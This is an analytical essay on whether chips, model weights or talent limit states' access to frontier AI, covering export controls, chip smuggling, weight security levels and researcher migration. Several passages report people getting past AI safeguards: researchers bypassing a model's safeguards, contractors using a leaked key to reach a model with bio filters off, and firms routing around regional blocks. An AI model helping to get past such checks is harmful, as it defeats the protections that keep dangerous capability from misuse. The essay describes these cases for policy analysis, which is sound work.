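Chinese companies can rent compute from the cloud, so China's share of the world's chips understates the compute they can use. Nobody outside the cloud companies seems to know by how much. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* finds that providers don't publish how much Chinese customers rent or, apparently, share the figure with the US government.

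BIS announced a rule against this on 16 November 2026, and it took effect three days later. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) sets out the terms. Exporters now need a licence to supply a data centre if they know that it will provide significant compute to companies with headquarters in China or another country under an American arms embargo. "Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, which is a chip's speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. For an H100, the calculation is:

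989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units per chip

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 chips

The limit is a small fraction of what a frontier training run uses, so it is low enough to stop one. Data centres that work together over a network count as one, but a Chinese company could presumably still rent a few hundred chips at each of several unconnected sites. That would be enough for small experiments or for serving a modest number of users.

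Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that the rule exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. Data centres that already served Chinese customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because BIS thinks smugglers are especially likely to send chips on from there. Companies headquartered in the United States are exempt from that requirement if the exporter files reports.

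### Smuggled chips

Smuggling is the most direct challenge to the idea that governments can control compute. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China through 2025, about a third of the country's compute. The 90 per cent range is 290,000 to 1.6 million, and at the upper end most of China's compute would be smuggled.

The researchers estimated the scale of chip smuggling in two ways. First, they added up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say smugglers diverted, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. They lowered this total to account for allegations that may be false or exaggerated, then raised it on the assumption that only about a quarter of smuggling comes to light. For the second estimate, they used journalists' interviews to multiply the number of black-market sellers in China by the number of chips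 each sells in a year. The two estimates had medians of 530,000 and 700,000, and the researchers combined them.

The two methods roughly agree, which is reassuring, but both depend on guesses about unobserved quantities. The detection rate, for example, is based on experience with tax evasion and corporate fraud. Trade statistics give some independent support. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of corresponding exports. Juniewicz, in *Trade data consistent with $3B of chips smuggled to China via Malaysia*, considers this gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. An earlier report from CNAS (2025) gave a median estimate of about 140,000 smuggled chips for 2024 alone.

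Smuggled chips make up a third of China's compute, which is a large share. But they total 660,000 H100-equivalents, only about 3 per cent of what Nvidia will make in 2026, so smuggling does little to close the gap between China and the United States. Smuggling matters more if the aim is to keep a state from reaching a fixed level of capability, because the smuggled total is about as much compute as xAI, a leading American developer, had at the time. A smaller state with that much compute would have enough for a serious laboratory.

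How useful the chips are for training depends on whether one company can collect enough of them. Two alleged schemes, one through employees of the server maker Supermicro and the other through Megaspeed, account for about 250,000 of the 300,000 H100-equivalents in the recorded cases. Many other sellers deal in batches of dozens or hundreds of chips, which can help with experiments and inference but are less useful for a frontier training run.

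### Chinese chips as a substitute

Chinese companies can also use Chinese chips. According to Blablová and Rahman, many of their teams already run finished models on Huawei's Ascend chips and save their Nvidia chips for training. This makes economic sense. When a model writes a long answer, its speed depends largely on how fast the chip can read the weights from memory. Epoch AI thinks Huawei's best chip and Nvidia's B300 may offer about the same memory speed per dollar, although it had to assume a price for Huawei's.

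This weakens McGuire's argument but doesn't refute it. Chinese companies don't need American chips to serve a model, and they can use each Nvidia chip freed from serving for training. But they still can't serve as many users as they would like if Huawei makes so few chips. The version best suited to serving is also the one that needs scarce high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects Huawei to make only about 320,000 of these chips in 2026.

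Training on Chinese chips is harder. Of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024, developers trained more than 90 per cent on Western hardware. In January 2024, the company iFLYTEK reportedly released the first Chinese language model trained entirely on Chinese chips. Developers often complain that Huawei's software crashes and is poorly documented. By mid-2025, the training runs Huawei had disclosed used only several thousand chips each.

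Critics worry that the controls speed up China's progress. If Nvidia can't sell in China, Huawei gets Nvidia's customers, their money and their help in improving Huawei's software. McGuire says such concern about Huawei was part of the reason for the H200 decision. The Institute for Progress (IFP), another American think tank, replies that Huawei can't meet the demand without better manufacturing equipment, and that Beijing will probably create a market for Chinese chips whatever the United States sells.

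Beijing's behaviour supports the second half of that reply. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong in November 2026 because the Chinese government had not approved large-scale imports. Several big internet companies had received only about 10,000 each.

This is also a problem for McGuire's argument. If compute is what China lacks most, Beijing should take every chip it can get. He said its refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic to win access to better chips, but when better chips became available, Beijing held most of them back too. It may be waiting for still better ones. More likely, it is accepting less compute now to build up its own chip industry. If so, part of China's shortage in 2026 is its own choice.

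The policy has not yet closed the gap. In July 2025 Blablová and Rahman found that the difference in speed between the best Western and Chinese chips had shrunk from about tenfold in 2018 to threefold. Epoch AI now puts it at nearly sevenfold and expects about 17.5-fold in 2027. Some of this increase comes from measuring 4-bit instead of 16-bit operations, because Nvidia's newest chips are especially fast at 4-bit operations. But Huawei has also had to make its dies smaller, probably because too many large ones came out defective. It hopes to get around SMIC's limits by stacking layers of transistors. The first Ascend chip built this way should arrive in 2030, two years after Nvidia plans to ship stacked chips.

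## The view that access to model weights is the limit

A state without enough chips to train a frontier model may still be able to copy one. Training costs hundreds of millions of dollars, but it produces a file of weights that costs almost nothing to copy. Some analysts therefore think that a model's capabilities spread when its weights do, and that security depends on who publishes weights and how well other developers guard theirs.

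RAND, an American research organization, makes this case in a 2024 report on protecting weights. Reproducing a model's weights takes the compute, data and training methods that went into them, while someone who steals the weights needs only enough chips to run the model and a description of its architecture, the way its calculating units fit together. The architecture is harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can memorize it, and a thief might be able to infer it from the weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and estimates that running such a model costs less than half a cent per thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

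Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, took the argument further in a widely read memo. *The AI Export Dilemma* (Winter-Levy, 2024) uses the memo to explain the case for strict control. Aschenbrenner expected AI to transform the balance of power within a few years, so he opposed building the most important data centres in the Gulf states. A host government with physical access could steal weights more easily, or seize the site if it thought a breakthrough was close. Winter-Levy adds that Saudi agents infiltrated Twitter in 2014 and 2015 and stole sensitive information. On this view, the location of chips matters partly because model weights are stored with them.

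### What one copy requires

RAND treated the chips needed to run a stolen model as a minor expense. Kimi K3 is a good test of this, because anyone can download it. It has 2.8 trillion weights. If each one takes up 4 bits, or half a byte, the model needs:

2.8 trillion × 0.5 bytes = 1.4 terabytes

Nvidia's H200 chip has 141 gigabytes of memory, so the minimum is:

1,400 ÷ 141 ≈ 9.9, or 10 chips

Servers usually hold eight chips, so one copy takes two servers. Moonshot's published file is a little larger, about 1.6 terabytes, presumably because the company stored some of the weights more precisely. That raises the minimum to 12 chips, which still fit in two servers. The two servers' 16 chips have nearly 2.3 terabytes of memory in total, and the model uses some of the remainder to store data about the text it is processing.

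Almost any government can afford two servers. A state under embargo could probably get the 16 chips in them too, since smugglers have moved hundreds of thousands of chips into China.

Running the model for many users is a different matter. Moonshot charges $3 per million tokens for K3, according to McGuire in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, and this price gives a rough idea of the computing involved. Suppose that a ministry has 10,000 officials who each use 100,000 tokens a day, and that an intelligence agency runs 5,000 AI agents that each use 10 million:

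Ministry: 10,000 × 100,000 = 1 billion tokens ≈ $3,000 a day, or $1.1 million a year

Agents: 5,000 × 10 million = 50 billion tokens ≈ $150,000 a day, or $55 million a year

These amounts of use are illustrative, and a state with its own servers would pay for most of the computing in advance. Still, the agency's agents need 50 times as much computing as the ministry, although both use the same free file. The ministry might manage with a few of the 64-chip groups that Moonshot recommends. The agency would need a large data centre, which it would probably have to fill with American chips.

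RAND's assumption therefore holds for a small team that wants a model's help with a few hard problems, but it is much less likely to hold for a state that wants to use the model on a large scale.

### Open release

Moonshot announced K3 on 16 July 2026 and posted the weights on 27 July. Since then, any state with an internet connection has been able to download them. Lack of access to weights can therefore hold a state back only from capabilities that only closed models have.

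Open-weight models still lack some of the most worrying capabilities, but not all of them. Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* tested these models on simulated intelligence and weapons-development tasks. Their performance typically fell between that of Sonnet, Anthropic's mid-range model, and its much stronger Mythos class. Anthropic still found many of them capable enough to cause concern.

Since users can remove an open model's safeguards, a developer may prefer to leave dangerous knowledge out of the model. Moonshot removed material about cyberattacks from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to K3. This cut the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent, according to The Next Web's *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (2026). K3 had scored 33 per cent, so other improvements added far more than the filtering took away. Moonshot published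 the weights on 4 November, and a user who wanted the missing knowledge back could presumably train the model on it.

The surest precaution is not to release a model at all, because another state can then get it only by stealing it. In August 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had a stronger model, Model 2, and had no current plans to offer it to outsiders. Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) also reports that OpenAI was slowing the release of its Astra model because it couldn't rule out critical cyber capabilities.

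### Theft

RAND's researchers interviewed about thirty experts, including security staff from frontier companies and government. They identified 38 ways to get at a model's weights, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a summary by Irregular, the security company whose chief executive co-wrote the RAND report. The researchers defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers each should be able to stop. From the third level up, they also recommended multiple independent layers of defence, so that an attacker who gets through one still faces the others.

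| Level | Attackers a developer should be able to stop | Independent layers |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | No number given |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | No number given |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates, industrial spies and disgruntled employees | 2 |
| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading state hacking groups | 4 |
| SL5 | Most of the few operations that the most capable states treat as top priorities | 8 |

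The first two levels are mainly good ordinary security, applied everywhere. At SL3 a developer keeps the weights in a few closely watched places, reduces the number of people who can reach them, and requires even those people to use software that makes copying the weights hard. At SL4 it builds the most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. SL5 would cut the weights off from every outside network except when customers are using the model. RAND concluded in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5.

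The experts disagreed most about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against anyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state.

They also disagreed about limiting how fast data can leave the machines that hold the weights. Frontier models are so large that a slow connection is a real obstacle for a thief. For a 1.4-terabyte file, the time needed is:

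At 1 gigabit per second: about 3 hours

At 1 megabit per second: about 130 days

Some of the experts thought such a limit would be extremely useful. Others thought it would be ineffective and would severely disrupt legitimate work.

In December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that security assessments placed both OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below SL3. Anthropic objected that RAND had made its assessments without access to the company's internal systems (Faisal 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*), but it doesn't claim to be safe from a capable state. In August it had said that its safeguards were not meant to stop sophisticated insiders, or states using chains of previously unknown software flaws, and that no frontier developer met that standard of security.

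Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied OpenAI and Anthropic, thinks they need to isolate their systems, control their suppliers more tightly and restrict what employees can access. Mehta, in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, notes that such measures could delay new models. A company that adopts them alone may fall behind its competitors, which is a reason to doubt that companies will reach SL4 unless a government requires it.

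Some protections also take years to build. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) sets out 43 measures, mostly for facilities, hardware and staff, and aims for security that can withstand state attacks by 2028 or 2029. Even if developers started at once, the most capable states would have two or three years to try to steal model weights before the protections were in place.

It is hard to tell how often anyone has stolen model weights. In September 2026 three researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian security firm, broke into OpenAI with the help of an Anthropic model, according to CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model*. Stealing weights usually requires breaking into a company's network, though a break-in does not guarantee access to them. RAND counted one case, or arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. The models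 belonged to Meta and the French company Mistral. But many of the national security experts RAND consulted said that most of the well-resourced state operations they knew of had never become public, so the short list of known leaks is weak evidence that weights are safe.

Weights are still easier to guard than most of what a developer knows. A later RAND report notes that a company can keep its weights on a few secured servers, whereas knowledge of how to train a model is scattered through code, messages and people's heads, and can leak in conversation. The main practical argument for concentrating on weights is therefore that a government trying to stop a model from spreading has one file to protect, in a few places.

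### Access through a commercial service

A state can also use a model without holding its weights. A Chinese-linked group did this in 2025 when it attacked about thirty organisations. If the developer notices such use, it can close the account.

Enforcing a ban on a whole country is harder. American developers block users in China, but three US security agencies (NSA, CISA and FBI, 2026) report in a joint advisory that Chinese AI companies get around the blocks. The companies send requests through grey-market intermediaries known as transfer stations, or through resellers whose systems automatically hide the user's identity. Teams share premium subscriptions, and their software switches routes when a developer blocks one. The companies wanted the models' answers for distillation, but an intelligence agency could use the same routes to get help with its own work.

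Chinese companies put effort into buying the answers of the best American models through intermediaries. They would have little need to do so if they had the models' weights, so they probably don't have them. That doesn't rule out theft by a Chinese intelligence agency, which might keep the weights to itself to avoid discovery.

Unauthorised access to a service is easier to undo than theft of a model's weights. In 2026 a few contractors at data-labelling companies exploited a flaw to get a key to Anthropic's models and used some outside their assigned work, including Mythos Preview. For about two weeks they could reach it without the filters that normally block dangerous biological requests. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it and closed the route the same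 day. Nobody took any weights, which Anthropic could not have recovered once they were copied.

### Government controls on weights and access

People who think weights are the limit naturally want governments to control them as they control weapons technology. The Biden administration tried this in January 2025, with the same rule that would have extended chip licensing to most of the world. Woodward and Rogoyski describe it as the first American export control on weights. It covered closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. An H100 performs at most 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second. If it averages 40 per cent of that speed, which is an assumption, the threshold works out as:

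10²⁶ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 × 10¹¹ seconds of work by one chip ≈ 8,000 chip-years

That is equivalent to running about 32,000 H100s for three months, so the rule would have applied only to very large projects. It exempted published weights. The Trump administration abandoned the rule in May 2025, before its main obligations took effect, so the licence requirement for weights was never tested.

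The June 2026 directive against Anthropic went further, because it controlled the use of a running model as well as the transfer of its weights. Anthropic had released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. Both use the same underlying model, but Fable has strong safeguards and Mythos has fewer. Mythos was available only to selected partners for defending computer systems. The government then learned that researchers at Amazon had found a way around some of Fable's safeguards. It responded with the licence requirement of 12 June, which covered even Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States and led the company to suspend both models worldwide.

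On 26 June the government exempted Anthropic's foreign employees and a group of trusted partners from the requirement for Mythos. On 30 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick withdrew the controls altogether, citing a new evaluation of the risk that the models would reach the wrong users, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. By then Anthropic had trained a new filter that, in more than 99 per cent of cases, blocks the technique Amazon found, though it also blocks harmless programming requests more often.

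The directive showed that Washington can close off a commercial service within hours, but it is much less clear that this kept a dangerous capability from anyone. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that several weaker models found the same software flaws that Fable had found for Amazon's researchers. Every model Anthropic tested could also write the one demonstration attack, including Kimi K2.7, an earlier model from the Chinese company Moonshot. Anthropic had an interest in this result because it wanted its product back. But if the company is right, the government cut off every customer over a capability that foreign users could get from Moonshot.

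The legal basis was also doubtful, because BIS had long held that remote use of software, like remote use of chips, was not an export. The law firm Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) points out that Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that legislators thought BIS lacked that power. The directive also relied partly on a regulation about military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but applied it to foreigners everywhere. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

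Cutting off access to models may slow the spread of a capability for a while and also give other states, including allies, a reason to acquire it independently. The French president warned that European governments couldn't build on models that might disappear overnight. Woodward and Rogoyski compare this with satellite navigation, where the United States kept the ability to deny other countries its GPS signal, and Europe, Russia and China spent tens of billions of dollars on their own systems.

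China has taken almost the opposite approach to services. *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (AsiaOne, 2026) reports that China proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies on 16 October 2026. The draft covers the deployment of restricted models abroad, but not access through websites, apps or programming interfaces. It exempts technology that is already public through open releases or papers, and it would simplify licensing for open-source exports. Kimi K3 and similar models would therefore remain free to download. But if a company needs even a simple licence to publish its next model, Beijing could block the release by refusing one.

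### The dispute over open weights

In July 2026, around the time of K3's release, 25 companies including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, OpenAI and Google asked the US government in an open letter to avoid "premature restrictions" on open-weight models. They argued that restrictions would push innovation abroad and leave the field to China.

Their argument is older, and Winter-Levy describes its supporters' reasoning in 2024. If American companies have no lasting technical advantage, which is possible, controls only send those companies' customers to competitors. American limits on commercial satellite exports may have helped foreign space industries in this way. Countries also find it expensive to switch systems once they have built on one, so the first supplier may keep them as customers for a long time. And governments that can't get American technology have less reason to cooperate with Washington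 on AI safety. Supporters included the investor Marc Andreessen, who wanted American open models to spread freely around the world, and Meta, which opposed any controls on weights.

Users also benefit, because they can adapt an open model to their needs and run it on machines they control, sometimes at lower cost. The June directive made this more attractive, since no government can switch off a copy already on someone else's servers.

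Defenders of open weights can also cite the failure of US export controls on encryption. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption as a munition and restricted its export, but the knowledge spread through academic papers and free software, and by 2000 the government had largely given up. Weights are just as easy to copy once they are public. They are much harder to produce, though, because a good programmer could write encryption software from a published description, while only a few companies can train models close to the frontier. A government therefore has far fewer sources to control, at least until training becomes cheap enough for many more organizations.

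McGuire worries mainly about later models. He expects the risk to become significant once open models are as capable as Mythos, because they could break into companies on their own after someone removes the safeguards. Timing matters because a government can lift a restriction on a harmless model later, at some cost to its industry, but nobody can withdraw a dangerous model once a company has published it. The companies' objection to "premature" restrictions would be more persuasive if they said how to tell when a restriction is no longer premature.

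The companies in this dispute have commercial interests in its outcome. Nvidia sells chips to people who run open models. Anthropic, which didn't sign the letter, sells access to closed ones, though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that it had never called for a ban on open weights. According to McGuire, nobody in Washington was pushing for such a ban. The real argument was about Chinese models, which the administration was reportedly considering banning.

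A prohibition of that kind would affect American users, but it wouldn't stop another state from downloading K3. The companies are right that restricting American releases would do little about this, since the best open-weight model is Chinese, but that also means their warning about handing the field to China came rather late. A few Chinese companies and the government that regulates them will mainly determine whether weights close to the frontier remain free for other states. Woodward and Rogoyski note that Beijing might change its mind about these releases if, for example, someone used a Chinese model to attack Chinese interests. States that rely on them would keep the models they already had but might not get the next ones.

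## The view that talent and unwritten know-how are the limit

A state can use a model it has downloaded or stolen, but it won't learn from that how to train the next one. Training requires experienced people, who some analysts think are harder to obtain than chips or weights. Much of what these people know is tacit knowledge, which MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, compare to riding a bicycle. Few riders can explain exactly how they stay upright, and children don't learn to ride from written instructions.

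If frontier training depends heavily on unwritten know-how, the ability to train frontier models will spread mainly when people change jobs or when newcomers learn by making the same mistakes themselves. The best evidence for this view comes from weapons development, so its strength depends on how closely AI development resembles that work.

### What bomb designers could not write down

MacKenzie and Spinardi, whose full study appears in MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*, interviewed American nuclear weapons designers and compared the histories of national bomb programmes. In 1942 Robert Oppenheimer, who would direct the Los Alamos laboratory, thought that about six theoretical physicists could solve the theoretical problems of designing an atomic bomb. By 1945 the laboratory had a technical staff of about 3,000. The physicists had understood the basic idea from the start, but they badly underestimated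 the practical work, which included learning to shape plutonium, cast explosives without cracks or bubbles, and make a shell of explosive go off at every point almost simultaneously.

Forty years later, designers had computer programs of up to a million lines and still relied on judgement. They called a prediction "pretty good" if the explosion's yield was within 25 per cent of it. A new designer took about five years to become useful, and the United States had about fifty good ones. One of them tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook but couldn't.

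Past attempts to copy nuclear weapons also support this view. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the first plutonium bomb. The Soviet team took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. About twenty British scientists who had worked at Los Alamos wrote a manual from memory. Britain's bomb took five years and differed from the original. According to American officials, China gave Pakistan a tested design, but Pakistan still spent several years mastering implosion, the use of explosives to compress the bomb's core.

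These delays don't measure the difficulty of design alone, because each country also had to produce its own plutonium or enriched uranium. MacKenzie admits this, and also that the designers had a motive to stress judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear testing. The first tests of the foreign programmes all seem to have worked, which he counts against a strong version of his argument. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes an experiment in which the Livermore laboratory asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from unclassified material. They succeeded, but they didn't have to build the bomb, and building caused much of the trouble in the real programmes.

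Tacit knowledge therefore seems to have cost competent, well-funded states some years. It didn't stop the Soviet Union, Britain, France or China.

### Why stolen plans do not produce a fighter

Five years after criticising Horowitz, Gilli and Gilli made a similar argument about modern weapons in general in *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (2019). They argue that copying a weapon is cheaper than inventing it only if two conditions hold. The follower must already have, or easily acquire, the industry and skills to use a foreign design, and the inventor's know-how must reach the follower before the weapon is obsolete. They argue that both conditions held around 1900 but that the growing complexity of weapons has since undermined them.

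A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Every added part can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts. Tolerances have also shrunk. Three screws that stick out by less than an eighth of an inch can make a stealth aircraft visible to radar. An imitator needs laboratories, machine tools and workers that can meet such standards, and civilian industry rarely has them. The Soviet Union learned from spies how the US Navy made its quiet submarine propellers, but Soviet milling machines weren't accurate enough to make them.

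The people who solve thousands of small problems during development remember why they chose one solution over another, which the plans often don't record. In Gady's interview *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way* (2019), Mauro Gilli said that stolen designs may be out of date or leave out how to make a crucial material. He said China had put more than $20 billion into aircraft engines over a decade, but its most advanced ones still exploded in ground tests.

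The Gillis contrast China's difficulty in matching the American F-22 fighter with Germany's quick success in matching the dreadnought. Complexity may not fully explain the difference, though. The Diplomat's *From the Dreadnought to Modern Stealth* (2019) points out that export controls and intellectual property law also keep American technology from China, and Imperial Germany faced nothing comparable.

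### Which steps carry over to training a model

Tacit knowledge can limit only the states that want to train a model themselves, because copying weights doesn't require it. American factories could never document a warhead well enough to guarantee an identical second one, but a copied file of weights is identical to the original and works just as well for someone who doesn't know how to train a model.

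On this view, the closest parallel in AI to the bomb designers' judgement is knowing which ideas will work at full size. In *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, a June 2026 paper on how governments could enforce a ban on dangerous AI research, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute cites developers who say that many ideas do well in small experiments but scale poorly. A full-size training run, like a nuclear test, is too expensive to repeat often. A researcher who has watched several runs fail can save a company a great deal of compute, and companies have little reason to publish their failures. A newcomer who reads only about the successes will have to repeat some of those failures.

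Preparing data takes similar judgement. A team has to decide which web pages to throw away, how much code to mix in and when to introduce the best material. These choices affect each other, so the team can't settle them one at a time.

Large clusters of chips raise something like the integration problem the Gillis describe. Meta reports that when it trained Llama 3 on about 16,000 H100s, faults unexpectedly interrupted the run 419 times in 54 days, or roughly once every three hours. Engineers who have seen such faults before will presumably find them faster.

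In other ways AI is much easier to learn than weapons design. Engineers can record almost everything that happens in a training run and restart from a saved copy if it goes wrong, whereas a nuclear explosion destroys the instruments closest to it. Small AI experiments take days. AI also does not need an industry of its own, as stealth aircraft do. Ordinary software companies already have many of the necessary skills, and DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund.

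### Where the researchers are

Scher roughly estimates that tens of thousands of people worldwide are relevant to frontier development. The figure could range from thousands, if it covers only technical staff at the leading companies, to tens of millions, if it covers every software engineer.

Hiring such people should be the quickest way to acquire what they know. Livermore had few experienced staff when it opened in 1952 as America's second weapons laboratory. It had access to Los Alamos's written records, but its first three tests were failures or disappointments. Inexperience may not have been the only reason, since Livermore had chosen not to copy Los Alamos's designs. Anthropic's founders, by contrast, came from OpenAI, and the company reached the frontier within a few years. But it also had American investors and chips, so its success can't show how much the people alone contributed.

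The best evidence on Chinese researchers concerns DeepSeek. An earlier study, Stanford HAI's *Policy Implications of DeepSeek AI's Talent Base*, found that nearly all of the company's researchers had studied or trained in China. In a June 2026 update for the Hoover Institution (2026), Emerson Johnston and Amy Zegart traced the careers of the 356 authors of DeepSeek's seven main papers. They found affiliations for 271 of them:

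145 ÷ 271 ≈ 53.5 per cent had worked or studied only at Chinese institutions

This is good evidence that China can staff a leading laboratory largely from its own universities. It fits DeepSeek's repeated statements that its main constraint is compute.

However, the most important staff may be less home-grown than average. Thirty-one people appear on all seven papers, and only ten of them have entirely Chinese careers. Unless the study lacks affiliations for many of the others, most of this core group has spent time abroad. The 80 authors with some American experience are also the most cited. An affiliation shows where someone worked but not necessarily where they learned what mattered, so the study can't establish how much DeepSeek learned from American laboratories.

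Johnston and Zegart also report that 70.3 per cent of the authors who had moved between countries ended up in China, and they conclude that the United States has a problem keeping the people it trains. The sample is weak evidence for this because it mostly misses the people who stayed in the United States. A Chinese researcher who stayed in California to work for Google, for example, would probably never appear on a DeepSeek paper.

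Figures on AI scholars' migration to the United States look more dramatic than they are, because the country was still gaining scholars in 2025, though far more slowly than in 2022. Stanford HAI's *Inside the AI Index* (2026) reported that the number moving there had fallen 89 per cent since 2017, and 80 per cent in the last year alone. The research chapter of Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) measures net flow, which is arrivals minus departures and can fall because fewer people come or because more leave. Net flow peaked at 324.6 in 2022 and dropped to 26.0 in 2025.

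The same chapter counts 220,520 AI authors and inventors in the United States. The flow figures are twelve-month averages. If they are averages per month, which the chapter doesn't make clear, the yearly gain was:

2022: 324.6 × 12 ≈ 3,900 people, or 1.8 per cent of the 2025 total

2025: 26.0 × 12 ≈ 310 people, or 0.14 per cent

A drop of this size would take many years to change the total much. It could still hurt if the missing arrivals included a few hundred of the best researchers. The data can't show whether this happened, because they cover everyone with visible AI work, not just those at the frontier. The data also leave out talent in China, America's main competitor.

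Switzerland and Singapore have about 110 AI authors and inventors per 100,000 people, compared with 65 in the United States, but neither has produced a frontier model. India has the second-largest total among the countries covered and hasn't produced one either. A large supply of researchers is therefore not enough, although probably few of those counted have worked on a frontier training run.

Governments can try to attract such people or to keep them away from sensitive work, but the two aims conflict. The June 2026 licence requirement, for example, kept Anthropic's foreign researchers from using its most advanced models for about two weeks. A lasting rule of that kind would protect some know-how from foreign governments but push some of the people who have it to work elsewhere. The DeepSeek data suggest that it is now rather late to limit the spread of know-how to China by keeping its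 students out of American universities.

### Algorithmic secrets

An unpublished training method is secret but not tacit, because it can be written down, perhaps in a few pages of code. A company can lose it suddenly if one employee leaves for a competitor. Judgement built up over many training runs is harder to take away.

Leading companies now publish less about their methods. Google, Anthropic and OpenAI no longer disclose how much data they use for their latest models or how long training takes, according to AlgeriaTech, a news site summarising the AI Index. Of the 95 most notable models of 2025, 80 were released without their training code. The AI Index also found that companies contributed to 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers of 2022 but only six of those of 2024. This drop is consistent with growing secrecy, though rankings of recent papers change as citations accumulate.

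Secrecy doesn't always delay rivals for long. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before answering, without explaining how it was trained. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model of the same kind, and published its method. The next month R1 briefly matched the top American model, according to *Inside the AI Index*. Knowing that the idea worked must have helped DeepSeek, much as Hiroshima showed other governments that an atomic bomb was possible. But this is a single case, and a biased one, because outsiders learn about a secret method when someone rediscovers it and may never hear of those that stay secret.

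Rediscovery can also be cheap. Scher cites an analysis of the new methods behind Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, which found that developers had worked out about half of them with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100s. Measured as total computation, the limit was about 10²¹ operations. If an H100 averages 40 per cent of its peak speed, the same assumption as before, this is:

10²¹ ÷ (989 × 10¹² × 0.4) ≈ 2.5 million seconds, or 29 days of work by one chip

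Eight chips would finish in less than four days. Almost any university could afford this, and Scher knows of no way to detect every cluster that small. Many of the measures he lists for enforcing a research ban therefore focus on people. They include rewards for whistleblowers, interviews with researchers and permanent auditors inside AI companies.

The other half of the methods needed more compute, and some of the most valuable ones show their full benefit only in large training runs.

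### Learning from papers and open models

One objection to this view is that much of the know-how is already public. DeepSeek's papers explain how it trained its models, and Meta described the faults that interrupted Llama 3's training. A newcomer can also download a finished model, study how its parts fit together and practise by training it further. There are plenty of models to practise on, and uploads to Hugging Face, the main public library for them, more than tripled between 2023 and 2025.

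MacKenzie anticipated part of this reply. He observed that machines can take over what people once did by hand, so a country can buy the machine without acquiring the original skill. He called such machines black boxes. Free software for training models on many chips is similar, because its users don't have to solve the problems its developers solved.

Before the 1991 Gulf War, Iraq tried to build a nuclear bomb with furnaces, presses, high-speed cameras and computer programs bought from Western companies. It had plenty of trained scientists, but when the war began it still hadn't solved the problems of producing nuclear material and designing a weapon. MacKenzie and Spinardi take this as evidence that buyers need time to learn how to use what they buy. Hymans blames Saddam's management for the same failure, so we can't tell from this case how much the lack of skill mattered by itself.

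The reply is stronger for AI than it was for Iraq, because a downloaded model already works. Improving on it is harder. Published papers mostly describe what worked, often in too little detail for someone else to repeat it. A state that learns from them can probably get close to an earlier frontier model, which may be enough if it wants a fixed level of capability. To stay at the frontier, it needs people who can solve problems nobody has written about yet.

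### If AI does the research

AI may also replace some of the scarce talent. Frontier companies are trying to automate the work of their own engineers and researchers, and Scher expects AI to do a much larger share of it within several years, though people still matter.

Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, suggest that language models could weaken the tacit-knowledge barrier even for nuclear weapons, by guiding less experienced staff through steps that used to require a specialist. The political scientist Alexander Montgomery is more doubtful, and expects states to struggle to fit new technologies into nuclear programmes. Allison and Herzog answer that general-purpose AI is so common that most states will already have people who can use it. They draw a comparison with Ukraine, where hobbyist drone racers became the core of the country's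 military drone force.

Their simulations can't settle the question because they don't test whether a model can teach someone to cast plutonium. They set the world's ability to detect a secret nuclear programme at 50 and a state's ability to hide one at 20, then assume different rates of improvement. The paper presents this as a way to structure the problem, not a forecast.

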